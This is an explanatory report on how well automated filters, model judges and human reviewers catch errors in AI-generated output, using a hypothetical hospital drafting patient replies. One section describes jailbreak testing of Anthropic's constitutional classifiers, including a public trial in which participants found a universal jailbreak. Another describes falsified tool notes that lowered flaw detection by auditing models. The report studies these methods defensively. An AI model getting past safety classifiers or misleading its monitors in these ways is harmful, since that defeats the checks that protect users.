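Raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 5% adds about 11 false alarms for each extra error caught, while raising it from 5% to 20% adds about 90. The right setting depends on how much worse a missed error is than a needless check, which can't be determined from the filter's accuracy.

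Anthropic described its initial automated checks for Claude Fable 5 as "deliberately conservative" and warned that they would sometimes block harmless technical work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company later cut the biology blocks by about 85%. According to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*, the 85% refers to harmless requests, and users should now have less trouble with questions about symptoms or lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model.

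Besides changing the threshold, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and updated its training data. A better classifier can reduce false alarms without missing more harmful requests, which loosening the threshold alone can't do. The 85% figure doesn't show whether more harmful requests now get through, because it counts only harmless ones.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the system handles the flagged request. In its newer Opus models, Anthropic blocks some flagged requests and passes others to a less capable model. A weaker answer is usually better for the user than none, so a cautious threshold is easier to justify when requests are passed on instead of blocked.

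False alarms also affect some users more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the share of test prompts Fable 5's checks diverted to a weaker model varied widely between benchmarks and reached 100% on one. The hospital's 5% false-alarm rate could hide a similar difference. If a tenth of messages concerned strong painkillers, and the filter flagged 32% of the sound drafts about them and 2% of the others, the overall rate would still be 5%, but patients in severe pain would wait longest for replies.

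### How long a change takes to detect

Suppose that an update raises the share of flawed drafts from 2% to 3%. Clinicians audit 200 random drafts a day, and the hospital wants a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed (a one-sided 5% test) and detects the rise 80% of the time when it is real (80% power). If the old rate p₀ is well established and the new rate is p₁, the number of audited drafts it needs is approximately

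n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. With p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.03, n is about 1,400, which takes seven days to reach. The number of patients who receive flawed replies in that week depends on how widely the hospital has released the update.

Smaller rises take much longer to detect. The auditors would need about 390 drafts, or two days, to detect a doubling to 4%, but about 31,000, or five months, to detect a rise to 2.2%. If severe errors doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000, detecting the change would take more than a year. An uncertain baseline adds to the delay. If the hospital had estimated the old rate from a sample no larger than the new one, it would need about 3,000 drafts in each sample to detect the rise from 2% to 3%.

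A hospital that runs the seven-day test continually will get a false alarm about every 20 weeks. A 1% test would produce one about every three years, but would take 11 days instead of seven to detect the rise.

The number of drafts the filter flags can give a faster warning, because the filter checks all 10,000 drafts. When 3% of drafts are flawed, it flags about 755 a day instead of 670. Chance alone moves the daily count by about 25 in either direction, so a rise of 85 would stand out within a day or two. The rise would not show what had changed, though, because the count would go up just as much if the share of flawed drafts stayed at 2% and the false alarm rate went from 5% to 5.9%, perhaps because patients had started asking about a new vaccine. And if the update introduced a type of error that the filter misses, the count might not change. The hospital could therefore use a jump in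 flags as a reason to audit more drafts that week.

### How well models judge other models' work

The 90% catch rate is an assumption, and the published evidence on model judges suggests that it may be generous. Maiorano tested a judge on 60 of the marketing assistant's answers, 20 that the automated gate had failed and 40 that it had passed. Two people and a model judge rated each answer without knowing the gate's verdict. Raw agreement can be misleading when raters accept most answers, so Maiorano also calculated Cohen's kappa:

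κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two people agreed on 83.3% of the answers. But the published figures imply that one accepted about 80% and the other about 90%, so they would have agreed about 74% of the time by chance. Their κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore only 0.36.

| Comparison | Agreement | κ |
| --- | --- | --- |
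| Rater 1 and rater 2 | 83.3% | 0.36 |
| Judge and rater 1 | 80.0% | 0.44 |
| Judge and rater 2 | 73.3% | 0.15 |
| Judge and gate | 63.3% | 0.13 |
| Rater 1 and gate | 66.7% | 0.17 |
| Rater 2 and gate | 63.3% | 0.00 |

Maiorano attributes the low agreement between the judge and the gate to differences in what they measure. The gate failed 16 answers for being too slow and four for taking the wrong path through the software. The judge, which received only the text, accepted 13 of these 20. It also rejected nine answers that the gate had passed, for problems such as invented product features, cut-off text or the wrong language.

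That is a good reason to use both kinds of check, but it does not show that the judge is accurate. The two people disagreed too often to be a reliable standard, and with 60 answers, each percentage is uncertain by about ten points either way. The study also covers only one system, and its judge came from the same model family as the assistant.

Planting known errors gives a firmer standard for measuring what models catch. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) inserted 145 errors into 55 research manuscripts, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% when prompted to cross-check claims. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any of the errors that reversed a trend. Supplying the figures as well as the text lowered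 the catch rate and raised the review scores.

The models gave the original manuscripts average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 in every group, including clear rejections, which human reviewers scored 3.4 on average. Nobody asked the human reviewers to look for the planted errors, so the study doesn't show whether people would have found more than the models did.

Both models are old, but a newer one did only slightly better in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of its own work (code, documents and scripts), each with five planted errors. It found 27% of the 150 errors in a fresh session, without the conversation that had produced the work. In the original session, it found 28% when it reviewed the work once and 23% when it reviewed it a second time.

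In the first version of the paper, Song claimed a clear advantage for fresh sessions. Song later withdrew most of that claim, partly because Song could not verify the records of one run. The later version supports only an advantage over a second look in the same session. About two thirds of the findings from fresh sessions matched no planted error, although some may have been real errors that the model made when it wrote the work.

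At a 27% catch rate, a judge would find 54 of the hospital's 200 flawed drafts. A judge with narrow medical criteria and access to the patient's record might do much better, or it might do worse if the hospital's errors are harder to find than Song's. The hospital can estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points by planting 100 known errors in copies of real drafts.

### Shared blind spots

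A judge added after the filter may miss many of the same flawed drafts, just as Butler and Finelli's separately written programs failed on the same inputs. If the filter misses 10% of the 200 flawed drafts and the judge misses 20% (both assumptions), 2%, or four drafts, get past both when their errors are independent. But if the judge misses 80% of the 20 drafts that get past the filter, 16 remain, and if it misses all 20, it adds no protection.

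Models can miss the same errors because they learned from similar text. If the drafting model and the judge both learned an outdated dose from the same old guideline, the judge will probably approve a draft that uses it. Starting a fresh session removes the earlier conversation but not the outdated knowledge. A judge from another provider may help, though its training data may contain the same guideline. A rule check against the pharmacy's current dose table is more independent, because the table doesn't come from a language model.

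An error can also pass from one layer to the next. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied language models that looked for security flaws in code using notes from an analysis tool. They falsified some of the notes to indicate either that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

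The experiments covered eleven model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. But every audit examined a single function in C or C++, and the effect may be larger or smaller in medical text. For the hospital, the risk would be that an incorrect note such as "dose checked" goes to the judge with the draft and leads the judge to miss the error it was meant to find.

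Telling the models to be more sceptical did not reliably help. Liu and Gao had more success when they verified each of the tool's claims in a separate request and then showed the model which claims had failed. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but another model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant. Withholding the filter's verdict from the judge is simpler and at least keeps the filter's mistakes from influencing the judge.

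### A safety classifier in use

Few companies publish a catch rate, a false alarm rate and a running cost for the same filter. Anthropic has published all three for its constitutional classifiers, which block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. They are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

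Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of classifiers on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so they stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, which was not statistically significant.

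The 95% applies to a fixed set of prompts, but real attackers adapt. In a public trial, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past the classifiers. Nobody got answers to all eight forbidden questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on all eight. The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, since participants got feedback from an automated grader and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Even so, a filter's catch rate can fall over time when people are searching for its gaps. Errors in the hospital's drafts don't adapt, so a measured catch rate should stay accurate for longer there, at least until the system changes.

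The successor uses a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and a more accurate one, which takes more compute, examines only what the first flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for an early version. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and flagged about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units of compute, compared with 3 units for running the second classifier on everything. However, the second classifier never examines what the first misses. If each caught 95% of the harmful traffic that reached it, the cascade would catch only about 90%, so the first classifier needs a low threshold for flagging.

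In the final version, the lighter check is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations the model already computes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation and a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless requests, based on a month of real traffic. That is 500 refusals per million harmless requests. If we assume that one request in a million is a real attack, there would be hundreds of false alarms for every real attack caught.

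Testers made 198,000 attempts against the final version and found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against a first-generation design. This is encouraging, but one weakness is too few to establish an improvement. By the same calculation as for the hospital's tests, one in 198,000 is compatible with a true rate as high as 1 in 42,000, which is worse than the 1 in 53,000 measured for the first-generation design. The lower cost is much better established than the gain in security.

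### Missing context and later harm

Suppose two patients ask whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and both get the same draft reply, which says yes and gives the usual dose. One takes a blood thinner, which makes the advice dangerous. A filter that has only the message and the draft must give both drafts the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Connecting the filter to the medication list solves the problem if the list is complete. If another clinic prescribed the blood thinner and the hospital has no record of it, the drafting system, the filter and the judge are all missing that information.

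The reason behind a message can be just as hard to establish. Rao and colleagues cite Anthropic's tool Clio, which analyses conversations in bulk but can't determine for certain what a user intended. A careful parent and someone in danger may use the same words to ask about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller.

Other harm appears only after the filter has run and the patient has acted on the reply. *Position*, by Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, argues that finding such harm requires connecting data on how people use AI systems with data on incidents and wider effects, and that governments should collect more of both. Rao and colleagues add that incident reports may miss harm that is spread over thousands of people and too small to notice in any one of them.

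Even if the hospital can link replies to later emergency visits, the total number of visits may not reveal much. Suppose it could trace every patient who visits an emergency department within a week of a reply, and that 1% would go regardless of the reply. Of each week's 70,000 patients, about 700 would go, and that number would typically vary by about 26 in either direction by chance. If bad advice caused seven extra visits a week, the hospital would need about 6 million replies, or 20 months, to detect the rise with the same test as before. Clinicians might find some of the seven sooner by reading the records of patients who went, since internal bleeding soon after advice to take ibuprofen would suggest that the advice caused it.

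## How often do people catch errors in generated work?

Automated checks will miss some of the hospital's 200 flawed drafts, and a nurse or physician then has to catch those. Most experiments on how well people do this use planted errors, as some of the tests of model judges did.

The closest match to the hospital example is *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025). Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and could edit them before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelt a medication name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one didn't treat a possible blood clot as urgent, and one attributed a child's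 signs of diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) to a stomach bug.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each of four errors in AI-generated drafts went uncorrected by at least 13 of 20 physicians. Epocrates, a medical reference service, puts the range at 13 to 15. Only one physician corrected all four errors. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it without any edits, which means another 20% to 40% edited it but left the error in. An edited draft is therefore poor evidence that anyone checked it. In a survey afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use.

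With only 20 physicians, these rates are rough. If 7 of 20 correct an error, the catch rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%. All 20 also worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing a reply from scratch, or therefore how many of the misses the drafts caused.

### What this catch rate would mean for the hospital

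If the hospital's reviewers corrected 25% to 35% of flawed drafts, as the physicians in Biro's study did, they would fix 50 to 70 of the day's 200, and the other 130 to 150 would still go out with errors. At an assumed 30 seconds per draft, reading all 10,000 would take 83 hours a day, or full-time work for about ten people. Reviewers would spend 71 to 100 minutes reading for each error they corrected.

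Reviewing a draft may take longer than thirty seconds. TechTarget reports one research team's estimate that it adds 135% to the time spent on a message, although the team couldn't be certain which drafts staff had read. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* argues that a human reviewer can make people trust a system more even if the reviewer improves nothing, so a patient who knows that a nurse approved a reply may be less inclined to question a wrong dose.

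A small simulation may overstate or understate how many errors physicians would miss in a working hospital. Biro's physicians had no real patients, which may have made them less careful. But 4 of their 18 drafts (22%) were flawed, compared with the 2% assumed for the hospital, and reviewers may be less alert when errors are that rare.

Staff also seem less willing to accept drafts in live use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the activity logs of 75 health professionals in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that overall use of the drafts was 19.4%. An unused draft can't pass its error on to a patient. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly all drafts before sending them. Neither finding measures how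 often staff catch errors, though, and Biro's physicians often edited a draft without fixing its error. The figure of 130 to 150 is reasonable for planning until the hospital has measured its own reviewers.

### Wrong advice to trained physicians

Physicians trained to use AI still make worse diagnoses when its advice is wrong. Qazi and colleagues showed this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

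Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unchanged, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three assessors, who didn't know which group a physician belonged to, scored the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with the unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

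Only half the cases contained errors, so if both groups of physicians did equally well on the other half, a 14-point difference overall means a difference of about 28 points on the flawed cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice may have been even larger.

The trial can't show whether the course helped. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the trial had no untrained group, and that untrained physicians might have lost more than 14 points. The trial also had no group that worked without advice. If good recommendations raised the control group above what physicians achieve alone, some of the 14-point loss would reflect the lack of those recommendations rather than harm from the errors.

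### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake, as Liu and Gao explain in their summary of earlier research on people. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as a draft that gives too high a dose. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem, such as the blood clot in Biro's test, because the system didn't raise it.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and less steeply, from 82.3% to 45.5%, among very experienced ones. In a smaller study, ten readers from the UK's National Health Service looked at mammograms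 with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

People may miss errors whether the work comes from a machine or a person. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If that holds for patient messages, a nurse who checks a junior colleague's drafts could miss errors for much the same reason as one who checks AI drafts.

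Part of the explanation is probably how people distribute their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people are particularly likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they already had a favourable view of AI.

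Anchoring is a related problem, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their judgement towards it. A nurse who reads "this is probably a stomach bug" may interpret the rest of the message as signs of a stomach bug. The evidence comes mainly from studies that vary whether people see a recommendation before or after forming their own view. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), which reviews studies of AI assistance, reports that people rely on a recommendation more when they see it first.

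People may also take fluent wording as a sign of accuracy, since they have learned to associate careful writing with careful thought. Sánchez considers this a reasonable concern but found no direct test of it. Such a test would be easy to design. Researchers could put the same wrong dose into a polished draft and a clumsy one, then compare how often people catch it.

Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were sound. That fits older findings on automation, but their study didn't vary the share of flawed drafts, so it can't confirm the explanation. If they are right, the hospital should expect its reviewers to miss a larger share of errors than participants did in these experiments, because flawed drafts are rarer there. Errors appeared in half of Qazi's flawed set, in 30% of Dratsch's later cases and in 22% of Biro's drafts. A nurse at the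 hospital who reviews 400 drafts a day would see about eight flawed ones, or 2%.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, notes that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. The physicians in Qazi's study had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still did worse with flawed advice, so the problem can occur without a shortage of time. But lack of time alone is enough to make people miss some errors. A nurse with 30 seconds may not be able to open the medication list and compare it with the draft, however sceptical she is.

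### Do experts do better at their own jobs?

Other studies have found little or no automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche counted nine studies that found it and four that did not, and compared the studies' participants and tasks. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested people with relevant expertise, including medical students, on tasks that weren't part of their work. Three tested experts on realistic versions of their own tasks and found much weaker evidence of automation bias. (These subtotals add up to ten, not nine.) All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on their own kind of work.

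Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many participants in the other studies had no reason to check carefully, since online workers typically want to finish as many tasks as possible. That is good news for the hospital, whose nurses know the work and answer to real patients. But expertise alone can't explain the difference, because Biro's practising physicians were handling ordinary patient messages and Dratsch's radiologists were reading mammograms, and both groups missed a great deal. The difference may come from the stakes, since neither group could harm a patient, or from how hard the errors were to see. An experiment that plants errors in drafts for nurses on an ordinary shift could help separate these explanations.

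### Changing how people review

Having reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the draft can counter anchoring. Liu and Gao report that this reduces over-reliance in studies of people, and Ziadeh and Knoche add that it can also make decisions more accurate. At the hospital, the nurse could mark how urgent the patient's message is before opening the draft. If she had marked the child with ketoacidosis as urgent, a draft about a stomach bug would look wrong immediately. At an assumed 15 seconds per message, this would add about 42 hours to the day's work.

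There is also evidence against it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved physicians' diagnoses if given before the physician had a hypothesis, but did little if given afterwards. These results are compatible if people who have committed to an answer become less responsive to all advice, good or bad. That would be a drawback for a physician who wants help with a difficult diagnosis, but would matter less for a nurse whose job is to find the draft's mistakes.

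Warnings about individual cases also look promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, in which 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green signal. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

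The interval includes both a very small benefit and a large one. Because every physician in the treatment group saw both cues, the trial can't show whether the benchmark score added anything to the case-by-case signal. The errors were also deliberate, which may make them easier for other models to detect than errors a model makes naturally.

A warning system may also make people less careful when it shows no warning, as the mammography study with missed cancers suggests. Suppose the hospital showed nurses the results of its filter, which flags 180 of the 200 flawed drafts. If nurses then corrected 80% of the flagged errors but only 10% of the unflagged ones (both assumptions), they would fix 146 a day, far more than the 60 they would fix at a flat catch rate of 30%, even though they would catch fewer of the 20 errors that the filter misses. This result depends on nurses continuing to take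 the warnings seriously, which is doubtful when almost three quarters of the warnings are false.

Making each draft easier to check would be a simpler improvement. The software could show the patient's current medicines and the pharmacy's dose limits next to the draft, and let the nurse correct a dose with one click. The experiment with 2,784 participants supports the one-click correction fairly directly. Sánchez proposes that ease of checking may also explain why AI improves cancer detection in mammography, where a reader can look at the marked area, but this is still a hypothesis.

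### Do explanations help?

If a system gives its reasons, a reviewer might spot where the reasoning fails. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 101 radiologists in the United States, each of whom diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

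| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI (percentage points) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

The ranges in the last column reflect whether the explanation was right or wrong. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists recognise bad advice. The table supports that conclusion only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis alone. They also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step.

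Spitzer and colleagues removed that advantage by repeating the analysis on cases where GPT-4's answer and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Step-by-step reasoning no longer made a significant difference. This smaller set leaves out cases where the model's help mattered more, so the effect may be real but too small to detect there. The experiment also measured diagnosis from scans and used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

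Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others. Nurses might similarly overlook an emergency if a hospital system offered them several alternative replies and none mentioned it.

Earlier research is also mixed. Liu and Gao note that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Sánchez warns that an explanation written after the fact may not reflect how the system reached its answer, so a persuasive one can raise trust without helping anyone detect errors. For the hospital, "the maximum dose is 3 grams, according to this line of the pharmacy table" would be useful because the nurse can look it up, whereas a paragraph on why the dose is appropriate would give her more to read without a source to check it against.

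### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The hospital can run its own version of Biro's test during normal work. Software inserts a known error into a real draft and puts the draft in a nurse's queue. If the nurse approves the draft, the software holds it for correction, so the error never reaches the patient. As with a model judge, 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

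Testing whether a change to the review process worked takes more planted errors. To detect a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 40%, with the same one-sided 5% test and 80% power as before, the hospital would need about 280 planted errors before the change and another 280 after it. At 20 a day, each set would take two weeks.

Planting twenty errors a day would raise the share of flawed drafts only from 2% to 2.2%, so nurses would hardly notice. Planting many more could make them more alert than usual and lead the hospital to overestimate their catch rate. The planted errors should also resemble real ones, and are best taken from those auditors have found in earlier drafts. If the hospital plants only wrong doses, it will not learn how often nurses catch missing warnings. At 400 drafts per nurse, the work needs 25 nurses a day, and each would see fewer than one planted error per shift on average.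 Within weeks, the test can therefore measure the team's catch rate, but not any one nurse's.

The hospital can have clinicians audit drafts before review and replies after it to find out how often reviewers damage sound drafts, which planted errors don't measure. If reviewers catch 30% of errors and add none, the share of flawed replies will fall from 2% to 1.4%. Confirming a fall of that size would take about 3,000 audited replies, or 15 days at 200 a day. If the share falls less than expected from the catch rate on planted errors, then probably either reviewers are introducing errors or the planted errors were too easy to catch.

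### Will reviewers lose the skill to review?

A catch rate measured this year may not last, because people who rely on a system get less practice doing the work themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, made this argument about industrial process control in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to watch the system and step in when it fails. But stepping in requires the skills that routine work used to maintain, and failures tend to happen in unusual situations that demand more skill than normal. The first generation of supervisors can rely on what they learned doing the job by hand, but later generations may never have learned it.

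At the hospital, a nurse recognises a bad reply about chest pain partly because she has written many good ones. If she spends several years only approving drafts, she may become worse at noticing what a draft leaves out. She would also be less prepared to write replies when the system is unavailable.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland, which had introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

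The study doesn't establish that the tool caused the decline. It wasn't randomized, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones, and other things may have changed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show a lasting loss. Sánchez found no other study that measured the effect directly. The tool detects shapes in a video image, which is a different task from drafting text, so the evidence for the hospital is only indirect.

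Weaker unaided performance may also be acceptable if endoscopists almost always have the tool, because patients could still benefit overall. In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, also in Sánchez's review, a similar tool raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The same reasoning is less reassuring for a reviewer whose job is to catch the system's mistakes, because she needs her own judgement most when the system is wrong.

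The hospital could have nurses write 5% of replies, or 500 a day, without a draft. Sánchez recommends research into audits of unassisted performance as a safety indicator, and the hospital could use these replies for such an audit and to measure the missing error rate for nurses working alone. At an assumed three extra minutes per reply, this would take 25 hours of staff time a day. Nobody has yet shown how much such practice is enough to preserve the skill.

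## Which outputs should be sent to a person?

Reading all 10,000 drafts would take hospital staff 83 hours a day and, at a 30% catch rate, would still leave 140 flawed replies. The hospital could instead have people read only some drafts. Whether that works depends on how much human review improves a draft and how well the hospital can tell which drafts need it.

### Does adding a person help?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people and an AI system performed separately and together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On the measures studied, the combination did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better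 alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The effect of the combination varied widely by task. It was negative when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and positive when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The positive result comes from only 34 of the 370 measured effects and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. At the hospital, writing a reply is a creation task, but a nurse who approves or rejects a finished draft is making a decision.

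Results also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combinations gained when people did (g = 0.46) and lost when the AI did (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

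*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* shows the same pattern in medicine. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but it was run only three times on the same six cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined, while the physicians wrote their own. The scoring also gave points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which may favor a model that writes at length.

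Some newer trials found larger gains. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. Physicians included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 62.3% of consultations without AI support and 74.6% with it. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't, although this difference was not statistically significant. Physicians without AI weren't allowed to look anything up, which probably inflates the benefit, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

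This result is compatible with the meta-analysis, because it compares physicians who have AI with physicians who don't. The hospital's question is closer to what a person adds to a system that already works. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested something like this with 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. A chatbot took the patient's history before a specialist appointment, either alone or with staff support. Appointments lasted 3.14 minutes on average after the chatbot alone, 3.17 minutes after the chatbot with staff support and 4.41 minutes without the chatbot. Patients' and physicians' ratings didn't differ between the two chatbot groups either. But staff could have prevented errors that appointment times and ratings don't capture.

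These experiments may also make people look worse than they need to be, because few of them give participants feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten told participants whether their answers were right. When people saw the AI's explanations and got this feedback, the person and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone (g = 0.30, though the interval includes zero). When people saw explanations without feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them may explain the difference. Still, telling nurses which planted errors they missed would cost the hospital very little.

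All of this evidence comes from people who see every case. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis divided the work in advance, giving some parts to the AI and others to a person. They showed a small average gain (g = 0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. Experiments have therefore hardly tested the idea of sending people only the cases where they help most, and the argument for it is based mainly on arithmetic.

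### When the system checks the clinician

The roles can also be reversed, so that a clinician does the work and the system picks out what deserves a second look. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool for this called AI Consult, which runs GPT-4o in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. The clinician makes every decision, while the tool shows a green tick if it detects no problem, a yellow bell the clinician may open, or a red alert the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

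*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. The published figures imply that the raters found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and a treatment error in about 57%.

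The study reports a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper's table add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports 20,859 visits with the tool, while the table lists 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits. The difference is too small to affect the results.

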